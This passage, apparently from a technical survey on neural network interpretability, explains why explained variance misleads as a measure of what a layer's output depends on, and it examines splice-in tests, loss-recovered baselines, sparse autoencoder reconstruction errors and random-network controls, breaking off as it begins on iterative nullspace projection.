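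Some layers are followed by a nonlinear operation, such as a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero one coordinate at a time. An arbitrary A placed before it would alter the result. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) explains that we can still multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output. We can also add neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, which add variance to the layer that no later layer uses.

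The choice of scale matters in practice. Delisle and Tan measured the unexplained fraction of variance for one released set of GPT-2 SAEs, both overall and outside the first component. The fraction outside the first component was 10.9 times the overall fraction on raw activations, and 1.03 times after they normalised each token's activation.

The argument proves that a network's function does not determine its variance shares. But the equivalent networks in the argument are hypothetical, and training might still tend to produce weights for which variance and importance agree.

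### How an error in the layer changes the output

To see what squared error leaves out, we can follow a small error through to the output. Let d = ĥ − h be the error in the reconstruction. A language model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities p with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the layer's coordinates, so a small error changes the logits by

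Δz ≈ Jd.

The usual measure of change in the output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where q are the probabilities after the error. It is the average extra loss from predicting with q when the tokens follow p. D is zero when d = 0 and is never negative, so its slope at d = 0 must be zero, and the first term that matters is quadratic:

D ≈ ½ ΔzᵀFΔz, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

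F is the Fisher information matrix of the output, and ΔzᵀFΔz is the variance of the logit changes across tokens drawn from p. Substituting Jd for Δz gives

D ≈ ½ dᵀJᵀFJd.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem about steering, where d is the vector the researcher adds. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that the network's second derivatives drop out, so JᵀFJ is the exact curvature of D at d = 0.

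Squared error is dᵀd, or dᵀId, where I is the identity matrix. It therefore puts I in the place of JᵀFJ. The two measures agree, up to a constant factor, if JᵀFJ is the same multiple of I on every input, which means that the output is equally sensitive in all directions. In the toy network, where we can measure the output change by squared error, the corresponding matrix is

JᵀJ = diag(0, 1).

An error in the first coordinate costs nothing, and an error in the second costs its full square.

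If a reconstruction drops the component vᵢ, and the sensitivity is roughly the same on all inputs, the average effect on the output is about ½λᵢsᵢ, where λᵢ is the variance along that component and sᵢ = vᵢᵀJᵀFJvᵢ is the sensitivity. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) summarizes this as importance equals variance times sensitivity. PCA ranks components by variance alone. One can instead train the reconstruction on the output's KL divergence rather than squared error, as in Apollo Research's *Identifying functionally important features with end-to-end sparse dictionary learning*.

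Sensitivity also varies between inputs. Take a vocabulary of two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, and suppose the error changes the difference between their logits by δ. The formula becomes

D ≈ ½ p(1 − p)δ².

For an error of δ = 0.1, this is 0.00125 when the model is undecided (p = 0.5), about 25 times the value of about 0.00005 when p = 0.99.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small was much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. They then steered three models towards different verb forms and measured how much this changed the probabilities of unrelated tokens. Choosing the steering vector with JᵀFJ instead of the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, moderately reduced these changes, by median factors of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. For the two larger models, they used an approximation and tested early and middle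 layers.

Salfati tested reconstructions by projecting GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto their top principal components. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Dimensions kept (of 768) | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

Salfati concluded that the high-variance directions are not the computationally important ones. The table supports only the narrower claim that the low-variance directions matter a great deal, because deleting them caused the damage. It doesn't show what deleting the high-variance directions would do.

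Salfati also added noise of equal size along each principal component and found roughly equal sensitivity across all 768 when averaged over tokens. This result and the uneven sensitivity that Wang and colleagues measured can both be true if different tokens have different sensitive directions. Equal average sensitivity would make squared error a reasonable guide to how much small errors matter relative to each other. A high FVE would still be a poor guide to how much the error matters in absolute terms, because 1% of a very large variance can be a large error.

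### Large errors

The quadratic formula is accurate for small changes. Picozzi compared its predictions with the measured KL divergence in 99 tests on 11 models. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, with a range of 0.948 to 1.224. Reconstruction errors are usually much larger than the changes in these tests. At an FVE of 0.9, the typical error is √0.1, or about 32%, of the activation's typical distance from the mean. At an FVE of 0.99, it is still 10%.

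For large errors, the formula can fail because F changes as the probabilities change. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) gives an exact version for a given change in the logits:

D = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) ΔzᵀF(p(t))Δz dt,

where p(t) are the probabilities after a fraction t of the change. If F stays constant, the integral reduces to the quadratic formula. Suppose that a model gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.99, and that a reconstruction error lowers this to 0.01. The exact divergence is 4.50, but the quadratic formula, which uses F at the starting point, predicts only 0.42. If the same logit change starts from a probability of 0.5, the formula errs the other way and predicts 10.56 when the true value is 3.90.

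J can change too, since the later layers are nonlinear. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), researchers gradually moved the activation after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output hardly changed within some regions but changed sharply at their boundaries. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and larger models. Well inside a region, JᵀFJ is small, but it does not measure the distance to the boundary. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that this robustness also depends on the direction of the change. Ranking directions by the effect of tiny perturbations may therefore give the wrong order for errors as large as those of a typical reconstruction.

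### Variance in trained networks

Training could in principle give each feature a share of the variance that matches its importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this with networks that compute several independent features and report each through its own output. In the basic experiment, a four-layer MLP received 32 binary inputs. One output had to return the value of a single input A, which is easy. The other had to return

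(W + X + Y + Z) mod 2,

which is 1 when an odd number of these four inputs are 1 and is much harder to learn. The network learned both perfectly on new inputs. In the last hidden layer, both features do the same job, because each determines one binary answer. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to the summary that Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give of the experiment.

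This difference makes PCA misleading. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top principal components, two were enough for the network's accuracy on the easy feature to be perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they dropped the top components instead, accuracy fell later for the hard feature than for the easy one.

They also checked that the network used both features. For each one, they computed the difference between the average activations with the feature present and absent, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. They could flip every answer about one feature without changing any answer about the other, except when they pushed the hard feature extremely far. Flipping the answers about the hard feature took smaller changes. So a direction with little variance had a large effect per unit of change, and squared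 error undervalues such directions.

Learning order accounts for part of the gap. The network learns the easy feature first, and training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the network was equally accurate on both. In transformers, features that the model output earlier tended to take up more variance.

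Networks don't always favour easy features. In one image task, convolutional networks without skip connections gave most variance to colour, the easiest feature, but residual networks favoured shape, the hardest. MLPs trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, slightly favoured the hard feature by the end of training. These exceptions make variance harder to interpret, because a researcher can't assume a fixed bias towards simplicity and correct for it.

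Braun and colleagues analysed networks with two linear layers, y = W₂W₁x, and described every pair of weight matrices that minimises the training error. Across these solutions, the hidden layer can take almost any form, as long as it keeps the information the task needs. To illustrate this, they chose a solution whose hidden activations traced the outline of an elephant. They then trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits and reshaped its activations on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

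These demonstrations do not show that ordinary training produces high-variance hidden directions that do not affect the output. Braun and colleagues also identified conditions that tie the hidden layer to the task. One is that the weights have the smallest possible sum of squares. Under that condition the toy network would lose its first coordinate, because the weight of 10 on a does not affect the output and training would shrink it to zero. Another is robustness to random noise in the weights. In this case, if the data have mean zero, the formulas imply that ranking the hidden directions by variance gives the same order as ranking them by their contribution to the output. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not tie the hidden layer to the task, and neither does good performance on new data.

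*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes that, in fully connected layers, training aligns the directions in which activations are large with the directions in which the loss has large gradients. When tokens follow the model's own predictions, the average outer product of these gradients equals the average of JᵀFJ. If the alignment were exact, the output would be most sensitive to the high-variance directions, and PCA would keep the right components. However, this is a hypothesis, and the network with one easy and one hard feature does not fit it well, because its output responded to smaller changes in the low-variance feature than in the high-variance one.

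### What a failed linear reconstruction leaves open

A low fraction of variance explained (FVE) may reflect the form of the reconstruction more than the amount of information in the code. Suppose a layer's activations are (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is equally likely to be any angle, so they lie on a circle. The best linear reconstruction from one dimension explains 50% of the variance, but a nonlinear decoder can reconstruct each activation exactly from θ alone.

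Lampinen and colleagues first measured how much variance the hard feature explained by predicting activations from the feature's final value. But a network can compute that value through intermediate combinations of W, X, Y and Z, and this regression misses the variance they account for. They therefore repeated it with a separate indicator for each possible pattern of the four inputs, which makes any function of those inputs linear in the indicators. The gap between the easy and hard features remained large when the network had learned both together, but disappeared when it had learned the hard feature first.

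Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme thought experiment. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them, so a system can in principle use information that no simple decoder can find. It is also too slow for many practical uses, and the researchers suggest that such computational demands may push trained networks towards simpler codes.

In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) reconstructed the small image patches that enter a convolutional layer from the layer's output. They scored the reconstructions by R², which has the same formula as FVE. They compared a linear decoder with decoders that added an MLP of increasing width, using 20 layers from five image-recognition networks. Each layer was tested with trained weights, random weights and weights optimised for reconstruction,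 which makes 60 cases. In 21 of these, the output had more channels than the number of principal components needed to explain 98% of the input's variance, and widening an already large MLP made almost no difference. Only 44% of the other 39 had stopped improving. For layers that really compress their input, a decoder's score is therefore a lower bound on how much of the input can be recovered.

The dispute over probe capacity also applies to larger decoders. The widest MLPs reached an average R² of 0.124 even when the researchers shuffled the targets, so a gain over the linear decoder is not always evidence of a nonlinear code. Comparisons between trained and random weights were more stable across decoders. In 18 of 20 layers, the same set of weights, trained or random, allowed better reconstruction with both the linear decoder and the widest MLP.

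Explained variance (R²) also differs from how much information a layer keeps. Spiridonov and colleagues could calculate mutual information exactly in simplified models of four layers from one network. In three of those layers, the trained filters preserved less information about the input than random filters did. In two of those three, the trained filters still allowed better reconstruction when there was little noise. Mutual information counts every direction that can be distinguished from noise, while R² gives more weight to directions with more variance.

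### What explained variance can guarantee

FVE has a practical advantage over probing, which can find only the properties that somebody thought to label. Reconstruction error requires no labels, so it can show that a code has missed something before anyone knows what is missing. Ignoring variance would also create problems. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network with only two outputs can depend on at most two directions of its last hidden layer, so a method that weighted all directions equally would mostly measure irrelevant ones.

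Variance can also limit how much the output changes. Suppose that the reader g never magnifies a difference between two activations by more than a factor of L. If V is the total variance of the layer, then

E‖g(h) − g(ĥ)‖² ≤ L²(1 − FVE)V.

This holds for errors of any size. There is a similar bound for a language model's probabilities. The largest eigenvalue of F is never above ½, so the exact integral gives D ≤ ¼‖Δz‖², and the average divergence is at most

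¼L²(1 − FVE)V,

where L now limits how much the later layers magnify differences on the way to the logits. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) derives a bound of this type for a model's last step, from the final hidden state to the probabilities.

An FVE close enough to 1 therefore guarantees a nearly unchanged output, but how close it must be depends on L and V. In the toy network, L = 1 and V = 101. At an FVE of 100/101, the bound allows a squared output error of 1, which is the entire variance of the output, and keeping only the first coordinate produces exactly that error. To guarantee an error below 1% of the output's variance, we need an FVE above 99.99%. For a transformer, L is hard to calculate, and the sharp boundaries between stable regions suggest that it is large. A low FVE guarantees neither a small nor a large output error. For example, the reconstruction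 (0, b) explains about 1% of the variance but causes no output error.

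## Replacing a layer with its reconstruction

### The splice-in test

Because the bound on the output error is hard to calculate for a transformer, researchers measure the effect of a reconstruction directly, by running the network on it. This is the splice-in test:

1. Run the network on an input, and record the activation h at the chosen layer and the output g(h).
2. Encode h into the bottleneck's code c, and decode c into the reconstruction ĥ.
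3. Run the network on the same input again, but overwrite h with ĥ when the run reaches that layer. The later layers then compute g(ĥ) with their usual weights.
4. Compare g(ĥ) with g(h), and average the difference over many inputs.

For a language model, researchers usually measure the increase in loss or the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the replacement. They also choose whether to overwrite the activation at one token position or at all of them. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, writes the replacement as do(x ← SAE(x)), using Pearl's notation for an intervention. This intervention is coarse because it removes everything the bottleneck did not keep.

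In the toy network, where h = (10a, b) and y = b, the test correctly ranks the reconstruction (0, b) above (10a, 0), but explained variance ranks them in the opposite order.

### What a successful test supports

If the output barely changes, we would like to conclude that the bottleneck carries what the output needs from this layer. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. From this layer onwards, the run uses only the reconstruction.
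2. No other path supplies the information that the reconstruction lacks.
3. Deleting the activation harms the output.
4. The decoder adds nothing of its own.
5. The test inputs represent the cases of interest.

A run can use more than the reconstruction if part of the activation bypasses the bottleneck. In the extreme case, a researcher adds the reconstruction error h − ĥ back to ĥ, which restores h exactly and makes the test trivial. Smaller leaks are common. For example, if a method rescales every activation to length 1 before encoding it and restores the length afterwards, the length never passes through the code. Delisle and Tan built an SAE with such a bypass, which copies the dominant principal component directly and leaves the rest to 64 active features. Splicing it in damaged the language models up to 44% less than splicing in a standard SAE. But its code contains 65 numbers per token,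 and a fair comparison has to count the extra number. With only 63 active features plus the copied component, the SAE kept 68–80% of its gain in reconstruction accuracy outside that component in three models and 99.4% in a fourth.

Information can also reach the output by a path that bypasses the replaced layer. In the variant of the toy network with a skip connection, the output gets b straight from the input, so it is still b when we splice in (10a, 0) or even (0, 0). The test therefore gives a perfect score to a bottleneck that has lost b completely. Overwriting a complete cut, such as the whole residual stream at every position of a standard transformer, rules this out, but overwriting only one position or one attention head does not.

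In the skip variant, deleting the hidden layer doesn't change the output, so the premise that deletion harms the output also fails. A reconstruction that preserves the output is informative only if a bad reconstruction would have changed it. At a complete cut, replacing the layer with a constant gives the same output for every input, so deletion must do harm whenever the correct outputs differ. If the layer isn't a complete cut, the researcher has to check whether deleting it harms the output.

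A decoder can supply information missing from the code, either as a constant or by computing it. If every test sentence has a plural subject, for example, a decoder that writes "plural" into every reconstruction will preserve the verb even if the code is empty. A decoder can also repeat the layer's computation. Since a layer usually preserves its input text in principle, a sufficiently powerful encoder could recover the text and use it as the code, and a copy of the network's first half could serve as the decoder. The splice would be perfect, but we would learn nothing from the code about what the layer had computed. Computation by the decoder is a serious concern for large nonlinear decoders but a minor one for SAEs, whose decoders only add up fixed directions.

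A result from testing a bottleneck on one kind of text may not hold for another. For example, Apollo Research cites earlier work in which sparse autoencoders trained on texts of one length failed on activations from longer texts.

Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion is about what the code contains, and it doesn't follow that the original network reads the same code. For any invertible transformation r of the code c, a second bottleneck can use r(c) as its code and undo r before decoding. It produces exactly the same ĥ, so both bottlenecks get the same score on every input. In the toy network, a code consisting of a + b and a − b passes perfectly because the decoder can recover b as half their difference. But the reader g never uses a + b, and the output doesn't need a.

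A failed test is also ambiguous, because a decoder can retain the information but return it at a different scale from the one the later layers were trained on. If the reconstruction is (10a, b/2), for example, the output is half as large as it should be, although the code contains b in full.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

An increase in loss of 0.2 is hard to judge by itself, so researchers often compare it with the damage from deleting the activation:

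loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_spliced) / (L_deleted − L_original).

A score of 1 means the splice doesn't increase the loss, and 0 means it is no better than deletion. In the toy network, if the loss is the squared difference from b, keeping only the first coordinate gives a score of 0 and keeping only the second gives a score of 1.

The score depends heavily on how the researcher deletes the activation. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0, and replacing the activation with its reconstruction raises the loss to 3.2.

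| Method of deletion | Loss after deletion | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Set the activation to zero | 12 | 8.8/9, or 97.8% |
| Set the activation to its mean | 7 | 3.8/4, or 95% |

The reconstruction is the same in both rows, but the missing share more than doubles, from 2.2% to 5%. The mean activation is a constant, so it contains no information about the individual input. With zero as the baseline, the bottleneck's score therefore includes a reduction in loss from 12 to 7 that a constant could have achieved. Scores from different layers are also hard to compare, because each depends on its baseline loss. If deleting a single attention head raises the loss only to 3.4, a reconstruction of that head's output that raises it to 3.2 recovers 50%.

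Loss also depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives this token a probability of 0.2 and two others 0.7 and 0.1, and the splice swaps the probabilities of those two. The loss is unchanged and loss recovered is 100%, but the KL divergence is large, at 1.17. Gurnee prefers KL divergence because of such cases. A commenter on that post replied that some differences among the other tokens may be noise that an explanation of the model can ignore, although cases where the model is confidently wrong may be worth explaining.

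Both measures are averages, so rare failures may barely change them. If a feature matters for one token in a thousand, and the reconstruction omits it and adds 5 to the loss on each of those tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.005. Loss recovered is still 99.94% if deletion raises the average loss by 9. A researcher who cares about those rare tokens has to test them separately.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

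Most published splice-in tests concern SAEs. To train one, a researcher runs a language model over a large body of text and stores the activations from one layer. The SAE's encoder converts each activation into a list of feature strengths,

z = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b) + bₑ),

and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them,

ĥ = W_d z + b.

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and the corresponding entry of z is the feature's strength. There are usually many more features than dimensions. Training adjusts the SAE's weights to reduce

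‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the strengths and λ sets how much it counts. This penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so that only a few features are active on each token. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

The penalty also weakens the features that remain active, which makes reconstructions systematically too small. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest feature strengths. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used this design to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

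The superposition hypothesis motivates sparsity. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and activating only a few at a time. If this is right, a sparse dictionary might recover the network's own features. But the training objective contains only h and ĥ, not the reader g. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active feature per token could assign a feature to every point in the activation space and reconstruct everything perfectly without finding any structure. Because its reconstructions would be perfect, it would also pass every splice-in test.

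Even with a finite dictionary, different training runs produce different codes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across runs. They suggest treating an SAE's features as a useful way to decompose the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

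Even the most important SAE features can fail to recur across training runs. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the loss rose when they deleted each one from the spliced-in reconstruction. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run. This happens because massive activations create a dominant principal component, which can be rebuilt either by a single feature along it or by several features that point only partly along it, if their remaining parts cancel.

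Deleting one of those features breaks the cancellation and damages the output. In four models, deleting only the part of each top-50 feature that is perpendicular to the dominant component reproduced 88–100% of the average damage. Deleting a feature can therefore do a lot of damage in the spliced run because other features in the dictionary compensate for it, even if the original network has no such feature.

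Delisle and Tan also changed which code training found while hardly changing the reconstruction. When they added a penalty on feature strengths to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the reconstruction error outside the dominant component changed by less than 1%.

### What SAE errors do to the output

The first large tests date from 2024. When Gao and colleagues spliced their 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, they recovered 98.2% of the loss, relative to a baseline that sets the residual stream to zero. They considered this score misleading because the baseline is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They therefore compared training compute, and found that a language model with the same loss as the spliced GPT-4 would need only about 10% of the compute used to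 pretrain GPT-4. By this measure, the missing 1.8% is large. The comparison covers only loss, so it doesn't show that the spliced model behaves like a smaller one in other respects.

Gao and colleagues also compared squared error with damage to the output. For SAEs of one design with a fixed number of active features, the two followed a regular curve as the dictionary grew. But at the same squared error, TopK SAEs did less damage in GPT-2 Small than other designs did, so squared error was not a good guide to damage when comparing designs.

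#### Errors compared with random noise

Gurnee asked in March 2024 whether SAE errors are worse than other errors of the same size. He replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with their SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original activations. Over 2 million tokens, the SAE reconstructions of the residual stream produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. The gap remained when he replaced the activation at a single token, so it did not come only from errors accumulating over the text. It also did not come from the reconstructions being too small. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

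The damage also varied widely across tokens. For individual tokens, Gurnee compared the SAE reconstruction with 500 random points. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, while others did far more. Rare tokens did not account for the difference.

Several readers argued that random noise is too easy a baseline, because a network ignores most directions and a random error falls mainly in those. One suggested that the result might even favour SAEs, because later layers might filter out small disturbances in every direction they read. Noise spread thinly over all those directions would then have no effect, while an error concentrated on a few real features would. Gurnee replied that this would predict consistently bad reconstructions, not a mixture of ordinary and very bad ones.

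Another reader partly repeated the experiment on the first two layers of GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, using random changes that matched the reconstruction error in angle instead of distance. In GPT-2's first attention layer, the random changes produced a very large KL divergence, contrary to Gurnee's pattern. The reader thought both results could be correct, because the random changes in the repeat were much larger.

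Later work in 2024 supported the objection about the baseline. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) report in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the gap disappeared when two follow-up studies replaced the random direction with the difference between two real activations. This comparison is fairer because real activations differ mostly in directions that the network uses. SAE errors therefore don't seem unusually harmful compared with other errors in those directions. Gurnee's measurements still show that the size of an error doesn't determine its effect, as expected from the sensitivity analysis above.

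#### Predictable and unpredictable errors

Engels and colleagues then studied the errors in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear map from the activation h to the error h − ĥ explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A linear probe explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Unstructured noise would not be predictable from the activation in this way, so SAEs miss some directions systematically. Larger SAEs also tend to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

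They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers they examined, enlarging the dictionary at fixed sparsity reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. A more careful search for the best feature strengths reduced the total error by 3–5% and hardly affected the nonlinear part. If the trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will not remove the nonlinear error.

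Both the linear and the nonlinear error increase the loss. When Engels and colleagues added one of them back to the spliced-in reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that error, with perhaps a slightly larger drop for the linear error. We can't tell from this whether the nonlinear error contains information the SAE failed to capture or a distortion the SAE introduced, because correcting either would reduce the loss.

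#### Errors in a single task

*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a later project, studied one task in Gemma 2 2B. The model reads a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate" and has to continue with a verb that agrees with "girls". The researchers wrote every activation as the exact sum of SAE features and an error term. They then replaced the error terms of the residual stream at the last token with their average over the data set, in all layers except the final two. The model's preference for the correct verb fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is a model with every term replaced by its average.

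Restoring about 25 SAE features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised the score to between 0.75 and 0.85, so the earlier error terms had contributed to features that later SAEs could represent. The model may compute these features gradually over several layers, with intermediate steps that an SAE trained on one layer doesn't capture, or the SAEs may miss some features.

A reader suggested a less interesting explanation, that a reconstruction without its error term is unlike anything the later layers normally receive. The researchers replied that the error terms must contain information about the particular sentence, because copying them from a sentence with the other kind of subject made the other verb form more likely. Both explanations could be partly true, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

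The project also shows how an average can mislead. The researchers kept about 1,000 features and error terms, replaced everything else with averages, and got a mean score of 0.833. But the score is a ratio whose denominator is close to zero when the full model has no clear preference, which produces extreme values. When the researchers restricted the data to 16,433 of the 50,538 sentences, on which the model was confident, the mean fell to 0.526. Even that mean was typical of few sentences, because the kept features and error terms worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the others.

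### Training on the output

If squared error is the wrong objective, the obvious remedy is to train the SAE on the splice-in test itself. In 2024, Apollo Research trained end-to-end SAEs, which minimise

KL divergence between the original and spliced outputs + φ‖z‖₁,

where φ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. At each training step, the researchers splice the reconstruction into the frozen language model, run the later layers, and adjust the SAE to bring the output closer to the original. Nothing in this objective requires ĥ to resemble h.

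At the same sparsity, end-to-end SAEs in GPT-2 Small caused less than 45% of the loss increase that standard SAEs did. The table compares three SAEs with similar loss increases, all trained on the residual stream before layer 6.

| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
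| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Many features of the standard SAE must therefore improve the reconstruction without helping the output much. Doubling the training data or enlarging the dictionary did not noticeably help the standard SAE, so its disadvantage did not come from too little training.

The drawback is that an end-to-end SAE can produce the right output by a route that the original network never uses. Suppose we add a third hidden number to the toy network that is always zero, and let the reader return the sum of the second and third. The original layer is (10a, b, 0). A decoder could produce (0, 0, b) instead, and the output would still be b. This reconstruction is sufficient for the output, but it carries b in the third number instead of the second.

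Apollo Research found signs of this in GPT-2 Small. After the splice, activations in later layers were much further from their original values with end-to-end SAEs than with standard ones, even though the outputs were about equally good. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting weights also learned quite different features, which implies that many different codes lead to nearly the same output.

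To discourage such detours, the researchers added the squared error of the activations in all later layers to the objective. These SAEs (the last row of the table) needed only slightly more active features, and later activations stayed about as close to the originals as with standard SAEs. Both kinds of SAE learned similar features across training runs. The standard SAEs used a penalty on feature strengths rather than TopK, and Paulo and Belrose likewise found that SAEs trained with this penalty are more stable.

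The extra terms cannot exclude every detour. In the toy example, the two hidden layers give the same sum, so everything after it is identical. The terms also bring back some of the problem with squared error, because they reward accuracy in later activations whether or not the output depends on it. Both kinds of end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training.

A high splice-in score is weaker evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features when the SAE was also trained to improve that score. Apollo Research considers this risk acceptable, on the grounds that a good explanation of a network should account for its performance.

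### Random networks and random dictionaries

Another way to judge an SAE score is to compute it where the SAE has nothing to discover. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of openly released language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the resulting activations.

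In many settings, the SAEs explained about as much variance in the random networks as in the trained ones, and their features received similar interpretability scores. These scores measure how well a model can identify where a feature is active, using a language model's description of the text that activates it. The scores dropped to chance when the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding. This suggests that much of the structure SAEs find comes from the text itself and passes through random layers largely intact. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for smaller models.

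Loss recovered, the usual splice-in score, isn't a useful comparison here. A random network predicts text very badly whether it receives the original activations, the reconstructions or zeros, so zeroing the activations does no meaningful harm for the reconstructions to undo. KL divergence from the random network's own output would still be defined, but a small value would only show that the SAE had preserved an arbitrary function of the text.

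Other measures did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as we would expect if features there respond to more abstract properties. In random networks, most features continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* describes another such measure. It uses a pair of SAEs, one for the input to part of the network and one for the output, and counts how many input features affect each output feature. These connections were always substantially sparser in trained networks than in random ones. Unlike explained variance, this measure includes what the network computes from the activations.

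Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the network unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. They first tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. Each data point was a sum of about 20 of these features. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%.

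They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some components held at or near random starting values. A frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change. A frozen encoder has random weights that determine what each feature responds to, and training sets only each feature's threshold and direction. A soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions, and each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction during training. The table gives results for one type of SAE in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active features per token.

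| SAE | FVE | Probe accuracy from one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing score measures whether copying feature strengths between tokens can change one fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing others, such as its language. In Korznikov and colleagues' significance tests across models and layers, trained SAEs explained more variance than the random versions in all 30 comparisons, and did better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. The paper's conclusion that the random versions match trained SAEs is therefore too strong.

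The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction that training finds useful. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction is extremely unlikely to match a given feature exactly, but a partial match of 0.6 is far above chance.

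The fully frozen versions are a cleaner control. They explained much less variance, but splicing them into the language model gave only modestly worse loss and KL divergence than splicing in trained SAEs. With 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, even a random dictionary contains many combinations that approximate a given activation. An SAE can therefore do fairly well on the splice-in test with feature directions that were not learned from the network.

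## Removing or exchanging information to test whether it is used

A splice-in test replaces a whole activation, so it doesn't show which properties in a layer the output depends on. To test a single property, such as part of speech, researchers edit only that property and run the later layers on the result. They can remove the property to test whether it is necessary, or exchange its value for one from another input to test whether the output changes to match.

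### Iterative nullspace projection and amnesic probing

The simplest way to remove a property is to train a linear probe for it and delete the direction of the probe's weights w, replacing h with

h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)w.

After its direction is deleted, a probe gives the same prediction for every input, but a new probe trained on the edited activations can often find the property along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore keeps training probes and deleting their directions until a new probe does no better than always predicting the most common label. The nullspace is the set of changes to the activation vector h that do not affect a probe's scores.

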